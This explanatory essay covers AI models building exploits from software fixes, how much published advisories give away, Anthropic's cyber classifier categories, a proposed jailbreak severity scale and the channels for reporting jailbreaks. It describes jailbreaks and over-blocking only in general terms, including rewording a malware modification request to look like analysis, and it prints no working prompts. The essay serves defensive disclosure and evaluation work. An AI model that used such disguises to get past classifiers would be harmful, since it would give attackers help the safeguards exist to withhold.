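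Several controls make the results convincing. In the Firefox test, a crash counted only if it happened on the old version and not on the fixed one, which showed that the model had found the intended flaw. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that web code cannot reach, and it also had to work only on the old version. For Windows, the researchers rebuilt each submission and ran it on a fresh machine to check that an ordinary user had gained full control. A separate model looked for cheating, such as tampering with the check. The models had no internet access, and all the Windows flaws dated from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised published exploits for them.

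Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The older Claude Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the Firefox flaws and Opus 4.8 triggered 11. The researchers then gave the three best models 50 attempts at each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered 7 of the 18 every time, whereas the other two did so for only one each. The models differed more in their ability to turn a crash into an exploit. Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

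Mythos Preview can build an exploit from a fix before many users receive that fix. Its first Firefox exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla puts fixes in its public source code before it ships them, and users would have waited 18 days for the release containing the fix for that flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the eight Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's managed update service takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled computers. Microsoft had rated exploitation as less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

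Anthropic did not run the models on the old code alone, so its study, like Trend Micro's, does not measure how much the publication helped the models. That comparison would be useful because models now find many flaws without a fix to guide them.

### The steps that Anthropic did not test

Xiao and colleagues say they left out three steps of a real attack: finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The Firefox exploits ran only against the JavaScript engine alone, which is usually just the entry point in an attack on the whole browser. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. A company's outer defences would therefore still matter, but writing the exploit used to require the scarcest expertise of any step. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed flaws.

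The researchers switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for the tests, so those models' scores show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from them. This is the right choice for deciding what to publish, because attackers can pick models without safeguards. According to Axios, some open models were already finding flaws about as well as Mythos Preview in June 2026, although finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it.

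Researchers outside Anthropic report similar results. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a researcher describes using Claude Code in May 2026 to develop an attack from a critical fix for Drupal, a system for running websites. The team had a working attack 51 minutes after the fix appeared, with one human intervention. The researcher estimates that an expert would have needed at least a couple of days without AI. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reports using AI to turn a fix for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour.

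Attackers have since automated the remaining steps. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* announced in November 2026 that criminals were running systems that read software updates, work out which flaws they fix and build attacks without human involvement. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* adds that one such system also carried out the break-ins. Google noted that many AI-written exploits fail and that automated attacks can leave traces that help defenders. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That share could rise if exploits stay this easy to build.

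### What a maker gains from a shorter advisory

When users install the software themselves, anyone can obtain the old and new versions. An attacker with a capable model can then find the flaw from the fix, even if the advisory contains almost nothing. The Firefox test is the best evidence for this because the models never saw the advisory. The Windows test is weaker evidence, since the advisory may have helped. *PoCEvolve* (2026) also found that fixes commonly appear without an accompanying report, so there may be no advisory to withhold.

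In 2026 Cisco nevertheless said it would publish less detail about each flaw and focus more on telling customers which releases are secure, because attackers use AI to write exploits so quickly. Under the new policy, low-risk findings generally get no advisory of their own. Help Net Security's *Cisco refines its risk-based vulnerability disclosure for the AI era* reports that the company may describe some of the changes after the initial release, but will still give full details of flaws that are critical or under attack.

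The Firefox result suggests that the shorter notices will not protect customers much, because attackers can still compare releases. A large release mixes security fixes with other changes, which probably slows the search, but Anthropic gave its models each Firefox fix separately, so the study doesn't show by how much. The shorter notices also give a hospital that can't restart its network this week less information for deciding whether an update can wait. In the Drupal case, advance notice of a critical fix gave the team time to prepare. Cisco's policy seems reasonable mainly because it still gives details when customers have to act on them. Holding back other details until most customers have updated also makes sense, since they are less useful to attackers by then.

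### How far this applies to a hosted assistant

A hosted assistant runs on its provider's servers, so when the provider retrains the model or adjusts a classifier, every user gets the change at once and outsiders have no old and new copies to compare. Often there is no public record either. Help Net Security reports that cloud providers frequently fix flaws found by AI without requesting an entry in the public catalogue. The argument that a fix already reveals the flaw therefore doesn't apply to this part of the assistant. Whatever the provider writes about the weakness may be the best information an attacker can get, so it needs more care than an advisory for a browser.

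Outsiders can still find a weakness that a provider keeps quiet about. When Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store buy things for free, the store replied that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks, without a published fix to guide them. A provider that stays silent should assume that some people know about the weakness anyway.

A weakness may also exist in other companies' models, because developers train them in similar ways. If one developer blocks a jailbreak and then publishes it, a rival's model may still be vulnerable. That model is like a computer without the update, except that the first developer has no update to send. Developers have to check case by case how often a particular weakness carries over to other models.

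Hardly any assistant is fully hosted. Companies often build on public frameworks that connect a model to tools and data. Help Net Security reports that more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software became public between January and August 2026, and that half of the year's total affected such frameworks. Only a handful of flaws in AI-related software have led to confirmed attacks so far. But a company that runs one of these frameworks has installed software, so the patch gap applies to it too.

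| Part of the assistant | Can outsiders compare versions? | Who is still exposed after the fix? | What should the publisher leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's model and classifiers | No, they see only its behaviour | Other products with the same weakness | Working prompts, and the reason the classifier missed them |
| A public framework | Yes | Every company that has not updated | Ready-made exploits; instructions for updating should come at once |
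| The company's own limits and settings | No | Nobody, once the company has changed them | Exact values, where they would help someone stay just under a limit |

The online shop with the refund assistant has all three parts. It could announce that its payment service now checks every refund against the original order, and tell other shops to do the same, without describing the conversation that exposed the flaw. If the flaw was in a public framework, the shop should also name the version to install, because attackers can already find the flaw by comparing that version with the previous one.

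### Measuring what a text gives away

A publisher needs a way to judge how much a draft reveals. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) define a measure of how much a model's answers reveal, which can also be applied to documents. They are concerned that someone can ask several harmless-looking questions and combine the answers into one that the model would have refused to give. A filter that examines each answer separately will miss this.

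The measure begins with a forbidden question that has a known correct answer. It compares the reader's belief in that answer before and after reading:

leakage = after × log(after ÷ before)

"Before" and "after" are probabilities between 0 and 1. If a text leaves the reader's belief unchanged, the ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the leakage are both 0.

Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief because the logarithm alone would measure only how much the belief grew. A reader who goes from 10% to 90% and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% both have a ninefold increase in belief, but the first has nearly got the answer and the second still has almost no idea. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

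In an invented example, an assistant has four components: a mail reader, a calendar, a file search and a payment tool. One of them fails to check who is making a request, and the forbidden question is which one. An outsider with no further information gives each component a 25% chance. The company considers three texts. The first states the security property that every component must check who is making a request. The second is a release note that mentions the fault was in a component that reads text, leaving only the mail reader and the file search. The third is a test plan that mentions the faulty component was new this year, leaving only the file search and the payment tool.

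| What the outsider has read (invented numbers) | Belief in the right answer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The security property | 25% | 0 |
| The release note | 50% | 0.35 |
| The test plan | 50% | 0.35 |
| The release note and the test plan | 100% | 1.39 |

The release note and the test plan together leak four times as much as either does alone, because only the file search fits both. If different teams approved them, each could reasonably have thought its own text was harmless. Whoever approves a new text therefore has to consider it together with everything the company has already published.

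Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much several answers can leak together. If a system caps the expected leakage from each answer at ε, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. The limit applies to the average over all the answers the system might have given, so a particular pair of texts can exceed it, as the release note and the test plan do.

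They also show that a cap on leakage can make answers less useful to honest readers. In their simplest mechanism, the system sometimes gives its real answer and otherwise returns a blank. If it answers 70% of the time, honest readers get 70% of the value. This loss is hard to avoid when honest readers want nearly the same information as attackers, but a system can be useful without leaking much when they want something different. A builder who wants to know what an assistant must check can learn all of it from the security property, which leaks nothing in the example.

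The formula is hard to apply to working exploits. Glukhov and colleagues used it on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, because a model's probability for each option is easy to measure. Nobody can list every program that would count as a working exploit. A model that can identify the faulty component may also still be unable to exploit it. For a real publication, counting how often a model succeeds at the harmful task is more practical.

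### A test to run before publishing

The comparison missing from the Trend Micro and Anthropic experiments is the basis for such a test. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make it. AI agents tried to trigger known flaws in real software with four amounts of information: the code alone, then a description of the flaw as well, then the location of the crash, and finally the fix. With the code alone, an agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the tasks, and the extra information greatly improved its results. A current model would score much higher with the code alone, but the design still works.

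A publisher can adapt it to a draft article, advisory or set of guidelines as follows.

1. Define the harmful task and an automatic check for success. Use a private copy of the assistant that holds only dummy data.
2. Collect what is already public, including product documentation, earlier notices and any public fix.
3. Have a capable model attempt the task with the public material alone, then with the draft added. Keep the tools and the budget the same.
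4. Repeat with a trimmed draft that gives only the security property, the control and the acceptance test.
5. Give the same three sets of material to someone building a defence, or to a model in that role. Count how often the resulting control passes the acceptance test.
6. Compare the results with limits set before the first run.

The fifth step is included because the first four alone would always favour publishing nothing. The table's results, for 50 runs of each kind, are invented.

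| Material supplied (invented numbers) | Attacks that succeeded | Defences that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Public material only | 4 (8%) | 10 (20%) |
| Public material and the trimmed draft | 6 (12%) | 44 (88%) |
| Public material and the full draft | 31 (62%) | 45 (90%) |

On these numbers, the publisher should release the trimmed draft. The full draft raises the attackers' success rate by 54 percentage points, and the details responsible barely help defenders. The trimmed draft raises it by only 4 points, but with 50 runs the 95% confidence interval ranges from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 16. If the publisher had set a limit of 10 points, it would need around 200 runs of each kind to be reasonably sure the trimmed draft stayed under it.

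That many runs could be expensive when a single Windows exploit cost about $2,000. A publisher can save money by measuring an earlier step, as Xiao and colleagues did when they counted crashes before exploits. The publisher should also record the time and cost of each success, because a draft that cuts the cost from $2,000 to $20 would help attackers a lot even if the success rate stayed the same.

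The choice of model matters as much as the number of runs. In early trials by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits. A publisher who tested a draft only with a model like that would mostly be measuring refusals, and might wrongly conclude that the draft was safe. The tests should include at least one model that will attempt the task. An outside publisher could use an open model without safeguards, and a developer can switch off the safeguards on its own model, as Anthropic did. Either way, the publisher has to isolate the runs and keep successful attacks private. If the task is itself dangerous, such as designing a weapon, multiple-choice questions like those of Glukhov and colleagues are a safer substitute.

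For a hosted assistant, the model playing the attacker should have the same access as a customer, since giving it the provider's source code would exaggerate the risk. The provider can then repeat the test against a few open models on its own machines. If the draft also helps someone attack those models, other developers probably have the same weakness and should hear about it before the public does.

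A pass applies only to the models tested. Opus 4.5 triggered 2 of the 18 Firefox flaws, while Mythos Preview triggered 14 from the same material. Nobody can withdraw a text once others have copied it, so a draft that only just passes with today's best model is already too detailed.

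## How Anthropic published Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards after a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of how it safeguards Claude Fable 5, a hosted model. Three weeks earlier, the US government had restricted the model because of a jailbreak. Anthropic listed the kinds of security work that the model's classifiers should block or allow, and proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It described both in terms of tasks and harms, without including any wording that gets past the classifiers.

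### From release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic supplies its models for defensive security work.

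Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

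The US had never used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner.

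Anthropic reviewed the report and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

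The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to say how much the new classifier added beyond blocking one technique.

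### Four categories of security work

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that someone who can find a vulnerability can either exploit it or fix it. "Prevent cyber misuse" is therefore too broad an instruction for a classifier, so Anthropic sorted security tasks into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Intended result |
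|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water supplies | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the harm could be severe | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission); writing exploits | Security professionals do this work every day, but it imitates an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
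| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | The work tends towards defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Installing security fixes; taking malware apart to see how it works | There is little or no chance of abuse | Allow everything |

Anthropic decides which uses to prohibit based on whether attackers or defenders gain more from them, but concedes that this balance varies among prohibited uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software to test whether it works. Anthropic still prohibits this because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it so often.

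Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what authority they have. An employee testing the company's network and a criminal breaking into it could send identical requests. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check whether the network's owner has agreed to the test. Similarly, the refund assistant cannot verify a customer's claimed membership tier from the conversation alone.

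Anthropic has since started to supply the missing information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that it expanded its verification programme to three tiers in October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and investigating incidents. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, and Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids.

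Anthropic tested the tiers on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, with a benchmark of ten multistage cyber operations and five attempts at each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. So verifying users can replace much of the guessing about their intentions. The benchmark measures only whether a model can carry out cyber operations, not how often each tier obstructs ordinary defensive work.

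Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss. Finding these flaws would give attackers something new, whereas blocking the discovery of flaws that many models can find would mostly hurt defenders. The boundary will move as other models improve. It is probably also hard to apply, since a request to check code for flaws doesn't reveal how well hidden they are.

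Anthropic is stricter about exploits, and blocks the model from generating them automatically even when the flaw is public. It does this because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or fix, as it had found in its own experiments with Firefox and Windows.

Some similar tasks fall into opposite categories. Taking malware apart is classed as benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Both requests might contain the same code, so the classifier has to sort them by what the user wants done with it.

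### The safety margin

Any classifier will sometimes block a harmless request or let a harmful one through. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get past. It calls these extra blocks the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

An invented example shows what this can cost. Suppose users send a million requests about security, of which 1,000 are harmful.

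| Margin (invented numbers) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 (10%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| Wide | 10 (1%) | 99,900 (10%) |

The wide margin stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That could be a good trade if the harmful requests would lead to attacks on hospitals, and a poor one if the attackers could get the same help from another model. Anthropic therefore has good reason to treat the categories differently, but it gave no error rates for them.

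The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier but reaches only tasks inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic considers the technique in Amazon's report minor. At the end of June it said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thinks making any model completely immune is probably impossible.

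### What the list gives defenders and attackers

A company that uses Fable 5 to analyse security logs can learn from the list that its work is benign. It can run a day's ordinary requests through the model, count how many go to Opus 4.8 instead, and report those as mistakes. A penetration tester can learn from the list that a block is intentional, and should apply for verified access or use a different tool rather than reword the request.

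The list also makes complaints easier to judge. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that when its author asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, the system switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's benign category includes education and high-level descriptions of cyber activity, so the switch looks like a false positive.

Builders would benefit from more precision about low-risk work. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but also to block a large fraction, which is too vague for a company to set a pass mark. The company would have to measure the block rate on its own tasks and repeat the measurement periodically, because Anthropic warns that the classifiers may change.

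An attacker learns from the list which disguises are worth trying. For instance, a request to modify malware is more likely to succeed if it looks like a request to analyse malware. But attackers could have worked this out without the list, because Fable 5 notifies users whenever it blocks something. Skilled testers didn't need the list either. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its launch documentation that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

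The list probably saves attackers some experiments, each of which risks detection by Anthropic's monitoring, so it gives them a small uplift. The uplift would have been much larger if Anthropic had published examples of borderline requests with the classifier's verdict on each, since these would show where the classifier fails. The categories describe what the classifier is supposed to do, much as a security property does for a system.

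Anthropic did not report comparing how often a model gets past the classifiers with the full list, with a list that names fewer tasks, and with no list.

### How the severity scale works

The government and Anthropic had disagreed in June partly because the industry had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in the same post as the categories. The scale, which it is developing with Glasswing partners, rates a jailbreak on four axes.

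| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
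| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about security expertise, while ease of weaponisation is about skill with language models. Capability gain is lower if the model produces dozens of supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert could tell which are real. A jailbreak might need an expert prompter and still produce something that would impress a professional hacker.

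The scoring goes as follows.

1. The assessor scores capability gain, from 0 to 4. If it is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.
2. Otherwise the assessor scores the other three axes and adds up all four scores.
3. The total determines a provisional level, which can be CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.
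4. The assessor may raise the level but never lower it, so the provisional level is a floor.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. It may have no near-term fix. Or it may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks into something worse.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

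Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same provisional level. Suppose one jailbreak is public, easy and broad but barely helps anyone, so it scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes. Another gives experts a major new ability but is difficult to use and hard to find, so it scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both total 10. An assessor who thinks the second is more dangerous can raise its level, but assessors can't lower the first one's level even if they think it is trivial, so a developer's staff may work through a weekend on a minor problem.

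### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that many programs use. It could let an outsider run code on an affected machine, and it became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw, and compares the scores at different times.

The example assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives an attacker something new and very valuable, so capability gain is above zero and the assessor scores the other axes. Today the same model behaviour has a capability gain of 0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The assessor therefore rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other axes, even if the jailbreak is all over the internet and works at the first attempt.

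The 2021 Log4Shell case also shows why assessors need some discretion in applying the scale. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which would limit the total even though Log4Shell affected much of the internet. The assessor could correct this by raising the level, because an undisclosed Log4Shell is the sort of critical flaw that Anthropic gives as a reason for doing so.

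Once Log4Shell was public, a model that only found the flaw added nothing, but one that quickly wrote a working exploit might have added a lot while many systems were still unpatched. An assessor therefore has to score finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. A rating should also include a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, so that people can later tell why it was high or low.

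The June jailbreak can be scored in the same way. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. If so, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, even though it took the model offline for more than two weeks. The government would have needed to check Anthropic's finding. Anthropic named the models it compared but did not explain how much help they had, and the task is far easier for a weak model that receives a hint about where to look than for one that has to search. The comparison also covers only what the technique had produced so far, and somebody with more time might have got more out of it.

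### What a publisher can take from the scale

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity by a level, even though the model hasn't changed. A jailbreak's discoverability score is 0 while the researcher who found it keeps it confidential, and rises to the maximum if the researcher posts it online.

| What the researcher publishes | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The harm that the jailbreak allowed, and the control that now prevents it | None, unless the description hints at the technique |
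| The working technique | Discoverability rises to its maximum |
| The technique, with software that runs it automatically | Ease of weaponisation rises too |
| A flaw the model found that every scanner already detects | None |

The last row supports including well-known detail in defensive guidance. A guide can name Log4Shell, list the affected versions and recommend a scanner, because attackers already have this information and leaving it out would only make the guide worse.

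A jailbreak can be dangerous even when the output used to demonstrate it is harmless. A careful researcher may demonstrate a technique on an old flaw because the result is safe to show, but the same technique might also uncover flaws that nobody knows about. Before publishing it, the researcher or the developer would have to test it privately on harder tasks and rely on the score from those tests.

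### Who should do the scoring

Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert. They can narrow the disagreement by measuring the axes. They could measure capability gain by giving the jailbroken model and a fixed set of other models the same tasks and budget, and ease of weaponisation by counting the attempts a novice needs. Two teams could then score the same jailbreak independently and treat the rating as reliable only if both reach the same level.

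Even a reliable score leaves out how a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber compares the scale with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide what to fix first, although the scores didn't account for whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach it. CISA has since replaced that approach with one that considers such factors. Resilient Cyber also cites research in which choosing fixes by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

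A jailbreak is also much less dangerous in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers. The online shop with the refund assistant would learn very little from a CJS rating, because its main worry is fraud, which Anthropic excludes from the scope of these cyber classifiers.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI developers owning the scale that rates their own products' failures, just as people would object to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. It would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author is a founding member of that OWASP project, but the objection is fair. A developer could avoid having to explain a severe jailbreak to its customers or the government by scoring capability gain at 0. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it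 applies only after the developer has chosen the four scores.

Developers may also be tempted to play down a jailbreak by comparing their model with a less secure one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two least secure of four leading models and none for the two most secure. A jailbreak of a well-protected model does add little if an attacker can get the same help from aaly protected rival, but every developer could then excuse its own failures by pointing to another's. Shevlane and Dafoe's test for researchers also suits developers, who should ask which rule they would want the whole industry to follow.

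CNAS wants the government to take over the assessment. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies, rate it, and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. That would answer the complaint about self-grading, provided the agencies had enough staff and based their decisions on test results. In June, the government restricted Fable 5 before any such process existed. Developers would still have to help, since they hold the models without safeguards, which are needed to show what a jailbreak could unlock.

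CNAS published its own four axes a few days before Anthropic outlined its proposal. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, added a third set. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum scores each of its axes from 0 to 3.

| Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is |
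| Breadth | Capability scope | Universality: how many prompts and subjects it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No direct equivalent |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent | Depth: whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or an agent's extended task |

Of the three frameworks, only CNAS's has a separate score for depth, which distinguishes an answer to one question from control of an agent for several hours. Both can involve the same offensive task, but the agent could do far more damage.

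The Forum's version treats capability gain as the most important axis and uses it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. This avoids a problem with adding scores, where a jailbreak that barely helps anyone could get a high rating just because it is easy to use and widely known. The Forum also warns that a capability gain of 0 does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it under their ordinary policies.

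Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will accept comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test its framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until then. A good first test would be for Anthropic, CAISI and an outside laboratory to each score Amazon's June report using the same evidence and comparison models.

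## Who should receive the details of a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can give different readers different levels of detail. The model's developer needs the exact prompts, because its engineers must reproduce the fault before they can block it. A company that has built an assistant on the model needs to know what the fault allows and whether to change anything until it is fixed. Most other people don't need to know about the jailbreak until after the fix, and even then they don't need the prompts.

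Developers want detailed reports. OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for reports of flaws in its software, with bonuses for high-quality reports. A reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate a bug and see when someone can exploit it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The developers among those experts also wanted to know the model's version and how the user reached it, since people may use the same model through a website or another company's product. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

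### Reporting channels in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats. Anthropic's terms are in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI's are in a July announcement (2026), which doubled the reward and turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private programme. Both companies require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, on terms described in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

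| Programme | Who can report | Reward | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | The NDA governs this |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

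Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the current terms mention only biology. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may tell people that it exists and that they take part. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's July announcement mentions an NDA without giving its terms. In the round that began in April, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

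Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because Anthropic gives its participants harmful biological questions, and detailed answers would be dangerous no matter who published them or when. A permanent ban on revealing that a jailbreak existed and how long the developer took to fix it is harder to justify.

Researchers who don't join a bounty can still report some jailbreaks directly to Anthropic, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such researchers have nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak directly and safely. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use to report a universal jailbreak involving biological threats. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general security bounty but gives an email address for them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Its instructions for both routes are brief and don't give a date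 after which the researcher may publish a jailbreak.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme for AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that the company wants people to report them through its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither had a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and neither guaranteed that anyone would act.

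Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that, under the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence", the company does not try to control what researchers disclose about the flaws it accepts, or how they disclose it. Researchers who want a reward must still give Google time to fix the flaw.

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, but a developer should have been able to recognise a report that serious.

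### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the proposal, both have a stake in it. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. The proposal would give researchers like them public credit, more chances of payment and clearer rules about what they may publish. They also know from experience what happens to a report after someone sends it, which few other people do.

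They argue that researchers currently have two bad options. A researcher can sign an NDA and possibly never speak about the finding, or post it on social media, where attackers may use it before the developer fixes the flaw. Researchers who report outside an official programme may also face legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Developers grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and benefit from giving low grades.

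Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that some developers may prefer not to receive reports, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but a slow or understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

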